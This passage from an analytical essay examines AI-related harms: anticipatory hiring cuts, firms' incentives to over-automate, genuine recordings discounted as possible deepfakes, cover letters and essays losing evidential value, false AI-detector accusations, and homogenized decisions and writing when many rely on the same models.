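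Suppose that ten of the insurer's 100 clerks leave at the start of each year, and that it expects software to do the work of 30 clerks in three years. If it replaces everyone who leaves, it will have to dismiss 30 people when the software arrives, at 20,000 each in severance pay and other costs, or 600,000 in total. If it stops hiring now, it will have 70 clerks by the third year and need not dismiss anyone. But it will be short of ten clerks in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, a total of 60 clerk-years. If it loses 5,000 in profit for each of these, the shortage will cost 300,000. The hiring freeze therefore saves 300,000, although the insurer has no software for the first three years. If dismissing people cost nothing, the insurer would do better to wait.

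Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, makes this argument about American unions, which make it more expensive for firms to cut staff. He expects firms in heavily unionised places to shrink sooner by hiring fewer people, so the losses fall on young workers instead of existing staff. The incentive to start early is stronger when each additional dismissal costs more than the last, because spreading the cuts over several years then saves more.

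Huetsch tested this on routine manual jobs across American cities since 1980. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of workers under 30 in these jobs fell by an additional 11% in highly unionised cities compared with lightly unionised ones. Their wages, relative to the average for routine manual work, fell by an additional 9%. Total employment in these jobs also fell sooner where unions were strong, but the less unionised cities slowly caught up, and most of the difference had gone by 2020. One would expect this pattern if unions changed the timing of the losses and who bore them more than the eventual total.

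All of this evidence concerns manual work and older machines, not AI, and many of the office workers whose jobs AI might affect are cheaper to dismiss than unionised factory workers. Huetsch's argument therefore applies best where law or custom protects existing staff. Employers who can dismiss people cheaply have less reason to act before the technology is ready, so impatience, bad forecasts or a pretext are more likely explanations for their early cuts.

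### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has already displaced people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

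The 19% gap is a difference in employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put employment in the more exposed ones at about 89, down from 100. Part of the gap would then come from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the fall to 89 could come entirely from reduced hiring.

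The gap also doesn't show that AI has taken over the work. Exposure is a property of an occupation, so workers can be in an exposed occupation even if their employer doesn't use AI. An insurer that stops hiring clerks because it expects software to process claims adds to the gap just as much as one whose software already does. The age pattern doesn't show this either, because under Huetsch's argument, firms preparing for automation will also keep their existing staff and hire fewer young people.

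Work Forward reports that two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, object that half of the apparent losses had occurred by June 2023, only about six months after ChatGPT came out. They find it implausible that firms across the economy could have redesigned their work around AI so quickly. But firms can freeze hiring without new software or redesigned work, so the objection counts more against actual displacement than against cuts made before work is handed to AI.

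Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that much of the fall in junior hiring comes from remote work rather than AI. Remote work expanded during the pandemic and is common in many of the occupations exposed to AI. New employees need more supervision than experienced ones and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everyone works from home (The Irish Times, 2026). Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from America, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimate the effects of AI exposure and remote work together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

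Their strongest point may be that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises. Neither using ChatGPT nor expecting to use it can explain a decline that had already begun. Fortune (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that also points to remote work. The researchers found that the gap between younger and older workers rose only briefly in jobs that require physical presence, such as nursing, but persisted in jobs that people can do remotely. They estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect in those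 exposed to AI.

This does not rule out a role for AI. Many jobs are both exposed to AI and suited to remote work, so any attempt to separate the effects relies heavily on the jobs that are only one or the other. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, while the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure was still widening in 2026. A technology that is still spreading explains continued widening more easily than a change in working habits that happened mostly in 2020. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split office jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine could more easily take over. For now, the payroll data are good evidence that young workers in these occupations are falling behind, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

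### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask what happens if AI does take over the work and saves firms money. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers may reduce other firms' sales.

Suppose ten identical firms share a market. A worker at one of them earns 125 a day, and an AI system could do the job for 105, so the firm would save 20 by automating it. The dismissed worker replaces a fifth of the lost pay through benefits or other work, and has 100 less to spend. If the worker would have spent half of that on the ten firms' products, the firms lose 50 in sales, or 5 each. The firm that automated still gains 15, but the other nine lose 45 between them. Together the ten firms are 30 worse off, not counting the worker's loss.

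If every firm automates one such job, each saves 20 but loses 50 in sales, leaving it 30 worse off. A firm that keeps its worker while the other nine automate loses even more, 45. Automating leaves a firm 15 better off whatever the others do, and this remains true even if all ten foresee the result. An agreement not to automate would not hold without enforcement, because each firm would gain 15 by breaking it.

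More competition makes this problem worse. A monopoly would bear the entire loss of 50 and keep its worker. With two firms, each would bear 25, still more than the 20 saved. With three, each would bear about 17, so automating would be profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation could correct the incentive. In this example the tax would be 45 per job, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. A universal basic income would support the people who lost their jobs, but in the model it would not change a firm's incentive to automate.

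With these numbers, the firms' total profits would be highest if none of them automated anything, but the model does not always give this result. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage. Replacing a worker who earns 100 therefore saves 70 and removes only 35 of spending, so some automation raises total profits. Each further job is harder to automate, however, and with very many firms in the market, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximize their total profits.

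The size of the effect in practice depends on how much of the lost spending would have gone to the firms that automate. Call-centre workers spend little on the services of call centres, so if only call centres automated, those firms would lose few customers. The problem becomes serious only if automation spreads through much of the economy. It then matters who receives the savings and what they spend them on. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their income on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and still find too much automation, but they reason from incentives and do not measure the effect. The payroll data show no economy-wide displacement so far.

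Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, develop a related model in which expectations matter more. A firm that keeps its staff earns more from each additional customer than an automated firm does, but it has to pay those staff even when business is slow. Suppose the firm with staff earns 0.5 for every unit of spending in the market and has a payroll of 40, while the automated firm earns 0.3 and has a payroll of 10. If total spending is 200, the firm with staff makes 60 and the automated firm makes 50. If spending falls to 100, the firm with staff makes 10 and the automated firm makes 20. A firm that expects others to automate and shrink the market may therefore automate too, which helps to shrink it. If the same firms had expected each other to keep their staff, they could all have done so.

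### Applying the removal test to job losses

The insurer that froze hiring has not handed any claims to an AI system. If everyone undid every hand-over but still expected the software to work, the insurer would still be preparing for it, and the applicants would still be without those jobs. If nobody believed that software could process claims, the insurer would go on hiring. The early job losses therefore pass the test and are harm from availability, like the bookkeeper's lower wage.

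The insurer's early cuts are closer to delegation than the bookkeeper's loss is. The bookkeeper's firm never intended to use the software, whereas the insurer is shrinking because it plans to automate claims. If the board dropped that plan, it would no longer have a reason for the hiring freeze. Someone who counts a planned hand-over as delegation would therefore say that the early cuts involve delegation.

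Real firms are also rarely as simple as the insurer. If its remaining 70 clerks could cope only because a chatbot drafted their letters, the insurer might need another ten people without it, and that part of the cut would depend on delegation. Most of the executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey already get some value from AI, so their answers don't show how many of the early cuts would remain if their firms stopped using it. Cuts for which AI was only an excuse would remain, but they would have happened even if AI did not exist, so they are not AI harms.

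Actual displacement fails the test. If an insurer's software is already processing claims and the insurer takes that work back, it needs people to do it again. The layoff trap fails too, because the sales are lost when workers replaced by AI buy less. If remote work caused part of the young-worker gap, that part would remain, but it would also exist without AI.

Displacement by many firms therefore fits the delegation scheme, usually as multi/multi delegation. The harm can occur even when nothing goes wrong between a firm and its system. The insurer may understand its software, give it clear instructions and be able to switch it off, and the software may pay every claim correctly. The clerks are still harmed, and in the layoff trap so are rival firms. Making the software work better would not help them. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more productive AI leads firms to automate even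 further beyond what would be best for them jointly.

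## Recordings, letters and essays that lose their value as evidence

The insurer's clerks could lose their jobs because software might soon do their work. Similarly, a recording, a job application or an essay can lose its value as evidence because software might have produced it. This can harm people such as the victim of an abuse that a bystander filmed, an applicant who wrote a careful letter, or a student who did the homework, even if none of them used AI. The three cases differ in whether somebody else must have used it.

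### How expected fakes weaken a genuine recording

A recording supports a claim if it would be more likely to exist were the claim true than were it false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose people think it 50% likely that an official took a bribe. If the official took it, there is a 50% chance that a recording would come out. If not, a convincing recording could still appear because somebody faked it, and *f* is the chance that people assign to this. Once they see a recording, their belief in the bribe should be

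(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *f*)

If *f* is 1%, this is 0.25 divided by 0.255, or 98%. If *f* is 20%, it is 0.25 divided by 0.35, or 71%. If *f* is 50%, a recording is as likely without the bribe as with it, so seeing one doesn't change how likely the bribe is. The table also includes a case in which people initially think the bribe is 10% likely.

| Believed chance that a recording would appear without a bribe | Belief after seeing it, starting from 50% | Belief after seeing it, starting from 10% |
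|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 85% |
| 5% | 91% | 53% |
| 20% | 71% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

Doubt about recordings weakens them more as evidence when the event they show is surprising. If 1% of recordings are fake, the recording persuades even people who thought the official was honest, but if 20% are fake, most of those people still think the official is honest.

The bribe and the recording are the same in every row, and only people's beliefs about fakes differ. If nobody has ever faked such a recording but people put the chance at 20%, the genuine one still leaves them only 71% sure that the official took the bribe. They may be right about the 20%, in which case they ought to be 71% sure, or they may overestimate how much forgery goes on. Either way, their doubt helps the official and hurts whoever exposed the bribe.

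More evidence can restore some of the lost confidence. If a second bystander independently filmed the same bribe, with the same chances as before, belief would rise from 71% to 86%. But if the same forger could easily have made both recordings, the second adds very little.

### The liar's dividend

The official in this example has a reason to call the recording a fake, and to remind everyone how good fakes have become. In *Deep Fakes*, an article in the *California Law Review*, Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video made with AI) help liars escape accountability for things that are true; a liar doesn't have to make a deepfake to benefit.

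Three political scientists tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation, in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, dismissing the story as misinformation. One version of the statement exploited general uncertainty about what is true, and the other tried to rally supporters against political opponents.

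In two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 participants, some people watched the clip and others read a transcript of it. Among those who only read about the remark, the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read it and saw either false claim.

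Video was much harder to deny. In February 2021, neither version of the claim raised support for the politician. In November 2022, appealing to uncertainty still failed, but rallying supporters against opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the change. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The later experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The two samples may also have differed.

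The text results are the strongest, but they are the least informative about AI, because anyone can invent a quotation without it. In an experiment with 2,996 people, the false claim gained the politician more support than an apology did, but its lead over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support.

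It is also unclear how much of the claims' effect came from making people doubt the story, as the bribery example assumes. Three of the experiments found no significant difference in belief between people who saw the claims and people who saw no response. In the last experiment, the researchers asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed it, compared with 36% of those who saw one claim and 35% of those who saw the other. Some participants may have supported the politician for other reasons, such as liking politicians who fight the press.

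For video, the evidence up to 2022 only weakly supports the liar's dividend. Video generators have improved a great deal since then, so the same experiments could well provide stronger support if repeated now.

Donald Trump openly described how a politician might use the liar's dividend. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag and a long white object from an upstairs White House window. Newsday (2025) reports that the White House press team seemed to confirm the video, saying that a contractor was doing maintenance. Hours later, Trump told reporters that it had to be fake because the windows were heavy and sealed. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the shadows were physically consistent and that the flags moved without the usual signs of AI. Trump also said, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have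 to just blame AI." He may have been joking, and little was at stake in this case.

### Three videos of a living prime minister

People can also dismiss a genuine recording when no liar benefits. On 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a press conference on video. Viewers thought they saw six fingers on one of his hands, a mistake AI image generators were once notorious for. They concluded that the video was AI-made and that Israel was hiding his death. One post making this claim had nearly five million views, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP. The light had made part of his palm look like a sixth finger.

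Netanyahu answered with more videos. In one, he sat in a coffee shop and held up both hands for viewers to count his fingers. Sceptics objected that his cup stayed full after a large sip. In another, he appeared with the American ambassador, and people compared his ears with those in older pictures. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a count of 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

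Three videos persuaded so few sceptics because they were not independent evidence. Anyone who believed that the government had faked the first would expect it to fake the second and third. To them, a new video was about as likely if Netanyahu was dead as if he was alive, so it gave them no reason to change their minds. Better evidence came from people outside the government. The coffee shop posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video with footage of the shop from the previous September.

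Even independent evidence does not always convince people that a recording is real. In January 2026, people online dismissed as AI-generated a video that showed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in a confrontation with federal agents eleven days before agents shot him dead in Minneapolis. *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)*, a newsletter article from that month, lists the evidence that the video was real: the BBC and CBS had checked the footage, a spokesperson for Pretti's family had confirmed that he was the man in it, and a local lawyer had filmed the same scene. According to the article, many of the doubters thought they were fighting misinformation. Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University, said the main problem is less that people believe falsehoods than that "they see real news and they don't trust it anymore".

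### Whether the doubt depends on delegation

Several people in the Netanyahu affair had delegated tasks to AI. Somebody posted a video, apparently AI-made, of a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether the press conference was real. Grok's answers labelled the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers, after fact-checkers had already explained them (Chowdhury 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). Others relied on a detection tool that rated the genuine coffee-shop video "96.9 percent AI-generated", though different tools gave the opposite result. Without this delegation, there would have been no fake video of Netanyahu on the rubble and no false verdicts from software.

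Some of the doubt would remain, because a viewer who has heard that AI gets fingers wrong can miscount them in a blurred picture without any help. By 2026 the best generators had largely stopped adding fingers, so the viewers were reacting to a false belief about AI, like the bookkeeper who overestimates the firm's software. Trump, too, relied only on AI's reputation in the window case.

The removal test is harder to apply here than it was to pay, because the result depends on what people know about the removal. If everyone knew for certain that nobody was using AI to make videos, the genuine recording of the bribe would be as convincing as it was before AI. But viewers normally can't know this. They have to guess whether somebody made a video with AI, so they may keep suspecting fakes even after people stop making them. The chess club likewise searches its players because it can't tell whether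 any of them is cheating.

The test also requires asking whether the doubt would exist without the AI capability. Some of it would: in 2017, before AI video was in wide use, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, tried to discredit pictures of police violence in Catalonia by mentioning fake photographs. Only the additional doubt counts as an AI harm. Suppose that without AI, people would put the chance of a fake recording of the bribe at 1%. They might put it at 5% if AI could make one but nobody used it for this, and at 20% with fakes circulating as they do now. Their belief in the bribe would be 98%, 91% and 71% respectively. Of the 27 points lost, 7 would still be lost without any hand-overs, and the other 20 depend on them.

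These percentages are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from the survey experiments, which varied what politicians claimed rather than what people thought AI could do. The part that depends on delegation is unlikely to be small in wartime. Chopra reports that by April 2026 AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false information about the war, between a fifth and a quarter of which involved AI. People who saw those fakes had good reason to raise their estimate.

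### Cover letters on a freelance platform

An application letter can be evidence of ability even if nothing in it is hard to write. The economist Michael Spence explained how in 1973. If a task takes able people less effort than it takes others, the able may find it worth doing when the others don't, so an employer can learn something from who has done it. Economists call such an act a signal.

Suppose that half the applicants for a job are able, and that before AI, 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the others wrote a letter tailored to the job. An applicant who sent a tailored letter then had an 80% chance of being able. Once chatbots write tailored letters for nearly everyone, those shares might rise to 95% and 90%. An employer who receives a tailored letter can then infer only a 51% chance that the applicant is able, even if the applicant wrote it without AI.

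Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data run from January 2021 to July 2024 and cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications by 212,000 people. ChatGPT came out near the middle of this period, in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform introduced its own AI letter-writing tool for paying members.

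Galdin and Silbert measured how well a letter suited a job by having a language model grade it on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. Tailoring counted double, and a letter almost identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for it. The scores run from 0 to 18. As a measure of effort, they used the time each freelancer took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was under a minute and a half.

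Even so little effort gave employers useful evidence. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a letter tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailoring enough that an improvement of one standard deviation in the tailoring score helped an applicant as much as asking for about $26 less, when the average asking price was about $149.

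By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Letters no longer predicted whether a freelancer would do the job well, although effort still did. Letters from the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT. Among applicants who used the tool, those who spent more time had lower scores. Letter scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about applicants from the differences.

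### Who loses when letters are cheap

The fall from $26 to $15 doesn't show who lost work because of it, and AI may have changed coding jobs in other ways at the same time. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Each freelancer has a level of ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. This effort is easier for more able freelancers. The employer sees the price, the letter and details such as the freelancer's reputation and country, and hires either the applicant who seems the best value or nobody. They fitted the model to the earlier data, then simulated the same market with letters that gave employers no information.

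Employers in the simulation hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Three features of the market account for this:

- Employers can no longer see who put effort into the letter.
- Reputation and the other visible details are a poor substitute, since they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.
- Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when employers choose mainly by price.

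Able freelancers with the highest costs lose the most, at 24%, while those with low ability and high costs gain the most, at 39%, though from a low starting point.

Average wages fall by 5%, and freelancers as a group are 4% worse off, even after allowing for the time they save on letters. Employers are slightly better off, by less than 1%, because lower wages more than make up for less able workers. Employers may therefore have little reason to object to the change, even though the best applicants lose a good deal of work.

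These simulated losses may overstate what has happened so far, because the simulation treats letters as worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also studied Freelancer.com, found that employers responded to AI-written letters by relying more on past work on the platform. It found no evidence of a change in overall wages or in how often employers and freelancers matched, but it followed the effects for only six months.

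The two papers hardly conflict on the number of matches. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs that find a freelancer falls by only about 1.5%, and the large changes are in who gets the work. Averages for the whole market could stay nearly flat while able freelancers lost jobs to less able ones. The papers differ on wages and on how well past work can replace the letter. Relying on past work also disadvantages newcomers, who have none to show. Cui, Dias and Ye point out that employers in other labour markets may have fewer good substitutes for the letter.

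### Applicants who write their own letters

Employers on Freelancer.com can't see whether an applicant used the platform's AI tool, so they trust all letters less, and a freelancer who writes every letter by hand gets less credit for it. Adding "I wrote this myself" would not help, since a chatbot can add the same sentence. Only 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release were written with the platform's tool, though freelancers may also have used ChatGPT or other programs, which the platform's data don't show.

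Most of this harm depends on other applicants delegating their letters to AI. If they all went back to writing their own, a tailored letter would again require effort, and able people would be more likely than others to send one. The freelancers who never used AI were harmed mostly by other people's delegation, as was the pedestrian whom Uber's self-driving car killed.

Some of the harm could continue through suspicion, as it does with recordings, if employers didn't know or didn't believe that applicants had stopped using AI. This may have happened on Freelancer.com. The average letter improved sharply in April 2023, when the platform introduced its tool, but employers had begun to give letters less weight some months earlier, soon after ChatGPT came out. They may have become suspicious before AI had changed many letters. But some freelancers were probably already using ChatGPT, and estimates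 for such short periods are rough, so employers could also have been reacting to actual use.

Employers who hired people with good letters, however, would eventually notice that the work was good and start to trust letters again. A viewer who takes a genuine video for a fake may never find out. If no one is actually using AI to fake either one, suspicion should therefore last longer for recordings than for letters.

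### Students who wrote their own essays

An essay is evidence of what a student has learned, and AI weakens that evidence in the same way that it weakens a letter. The student may also be accused of cheating if a teacher suspects that a chatbot wrote the essay, whereas an employer with the same suspicion about a freelancer's letter simply hires somebody else.

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. If a school treats every flag from a detector as proof of cheating, a larger share of its accusations will be false when fewer students cheat. Suppose the school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that flags 90% of the AI-written essays and, by mistake, 2% of the others. If 100 students used AI, it flags 90 of them and 18 honest students, so one flagged student in six is innocent. If only 20 used AI, it flags 18 of them and about 20 honest students, so more than half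 of the flagged students are innocent. If nobody used AI, it still flags 20 students, all of them innocent.

A low error rate per essay also adds up over many essays. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest essays, an honest student who hands in 30 has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once. This assumes that the errors are random. If the detector tends to misjudge a particular style of writing, some students will be flagged repeatedly and others almost never.

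School records are a poor guide to how many students are falsely accused of using AI. A school that wrongly finds a student guilty will record the accusation as correct, and an innocent student may confess to get a lighter penalty. A better way to estimate how often a detector wrongly flags students' work is to test it on essays written before ChatGPT was released.

Mistakes about other kinds of material suggest how such accusations arise. The 96.9% figure that a detection tool gave for Netanyahu's coffee-shop video looked precise but was wrong. The tool judged video, so its mistake doesn't show how often text detectors err, but a teacher could find a similar number just as persuasive. Chopra also reports that social media users wrongly accused the *New York Times* of publishing AI-generated pictures, including one of a large crowd in Tehran. A newspaper can point to its photographer and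 the original file, but a student who wrote an essay alone in one evening may have no comparable evidence.

Writing quality is also weak evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote a letter. Before ChatGPT existed, some freelancers wrote letters that scored 12 or more out of 18, as good as the average letter from the platform's AI tool. A reader who treated high quality as a sign of AI would have been most likely to wrongly accuse the best human writers.

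False accusations can involve two separate acts of delegation, as students may delegate their writing to a chatbot and teachers may delegate the checking to a detector. If the students do their own writing but the school keeps its detector, the 20 innocent students in the example still come under suspicion. This harm therefore depends on delegation by the school, even though no student delegated anything. It might not depend on delegation in the narrow sense if a teacher reads the detector's result and then decides whom to accuse.

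If the school also gives up the detector, teachers can accuse students only on the basis of their own reading. Some accusations would remain, because a teacher who knows what chatbots can write may still suspect an essay that is unusually fluent or unlike the student's earlier work. Teachers could already suspect a parent or a paid ghostwriter before chatbots, so only the additional suspicions count as an AI harm.

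Honest students may also have to protect themselves, for instance by saving every draft or recording their screens while they write. Chesney and Citron foresaw a commercial "alibi service" that would similarly protect people who fear deepfakes by recording their whole lives, with a great loss of privacy. A school might instead replace essays with handwritten exams, on which students can't show what they would do with a week in the library. If the school does this because students could use AI, they lose that opportunity even if none of them has ever used it.

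## Writing, ideas and research that grow more alike

An employer learns little about an applicant from a cover letter that a chatbot wrote, and the letter may also resemble other applicants' letters. Researchers call it homogenization when the work or decisions of a group become more alike. It can happen even while each member's work improves. Researchers have looked for it in short stories, research papers, hiring and everyday speech.

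AI could make people more alike in at least three ways. Many institutions may let the same system decide for them, people may accept a system's suggestions while still deciding for themselves, and people who never use AI may pick up its style from others. These differ in how much delegation they involve and in how good the evidence for them is.

### How agreement can make a group less accurate

Sameness is often useful. Drivers should all keep to the same side of the road, and scientists need to agree on what a kilogram is. Sameness does harm when a group relies on its members to make different mistakes.

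Suppose three judges decide cases by majority vote, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority does better than a single judge because two judges can outvote a third who is wrong. If all three instead follow one AI model that is right 70% of the time, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

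The court can become less accurate even if every judge becomes more accurate. If all three judges follow a model that is right 75% of the time, each judge's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the majority's falls by 3.4. One judge can't prevent this by refusing to use the model, since the other two form a majority. The court becomes more accurate only if the model is right more than 78.4% of the time. With five independent judges, that threshold rises to 83.7%.

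Using three different models would help only if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' answers are strongly correlated, even when those answers are wrong. If the three models gave one shared answer in half of all cases and erred independently in the rest, the majority would be right 74.2% of the time, about halfway between the two earlier figures.

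### One algorithm for many employers

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The paper calls this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. It showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. This adds to the usual worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change.

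In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own reviewers or with a more accurate algorithm that one vendor sells to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, so the firm that hires second has to take the second name on it.

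As a simplified example, suppose two firms consider the same applicants, of whom one is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own reviewers put the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, while the algorithm puts her first 80% of the time. If both firms use their own reviewers, and the reviewers err independently, both firms miss her in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. If both use the algorithm, both miss her in 20% of cases, so she is more likely to be hired by neither firm even though the algorithm is more accurate.

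Each firm still has a reason to use it, as its chance of hiring her shows:

| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance whatever its rival does. But if both switch, each firm's chance falls from 42% to 40%. Together they would do best if only one switched, because one or the other would then hire her 92% of the time.

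With these numbers, the firms fall into the trap only if the algorithm spots her between 75% and 84% of the time. If it were less accurate, a firm whose rival used it would do better with its own reviewers. If it were more accurate, sharing it would be better than having two sets of reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurate human reviewers are, some more accurate algorithm would create such a trap, provided that the rankings meet two conditions:

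- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is on average better than the second name on it.
- A firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

The proof doesn't show that every shared algorithm does harm, or how large the loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare can fall in its own model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

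A small average loss can hide a large loss for one applicant. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they share an algorithm, the chance is 20%. Buying algorithms from different vendors may not solve this problem. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring with language models, suggests that different models may acquire similar biases, particularly about age, during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. An older applicant could then face the same prejudice at every firm, and auditing one model at a time would not show how often this happens.

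If employers stopped delegating screening to AI, they would again rely on separate human reviewers. Those reviewers may share some prejudices, but people held those prejudices before AI. The harm AI added would disappear, so it depends on delegation. When many firms use one system, this is multi/single delegation. If they use several models with the same flaws, one could call it multi/multi delegation instead, but the four-way scheme covers it either way.

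### Measuring how alike texts are

Stories and essays are harder to compare than rankings. Researchers usually have a language model turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine over all pairs of texts measures how alike a group's texts are. To measure the range of topics the texts cover, researchers can instead calculate how spread out the embeddings are.

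The average score can change even if people aren't writing more similar things. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu of 6.06 million comments on two political Reddit forums. That study had suggested that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that liberals' comments changed far less.

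Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to its first 10 words, then to its first 150. The same comments had an average similarity of 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times as large as the change the earlier study had reported. They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, so that only length still reflected who wrote it and when. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Once they corrected for length, no clear difference remained. The two camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, and had stopped doing so before ChatGPT came out.

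The error is most likely in studies that follow a website over several years, because the length of people's posts changes, and in studies that use embedding models never trained to compare sentences. It is much less likely in an experiment where everyone writes a text of the same length at about the same time.

### Short stories with AI ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Of the writers who could ask for ideas, 88% did so at least once. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing that any of the writers had access to AI.

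When writers had access to five ideas, the raters scored their stories 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which here meant how suitable and publishable a story was. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained little.

But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser report these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people who worked alone, which was only 8.1 points. The increases were too large to be due to chance, but a reader might not notice them. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI while readers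 get a narrower choice of stories.

How people receive AI ideas may matter more than whether they use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having AI play ten characters, which together produced 300 varied plots for the writers to draw on. It suggests that the stories in the original experiment may have grown more alike because everyone got ideas from the same AI set up in the same way. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also warns that generalising from existing studies is risky because they test only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

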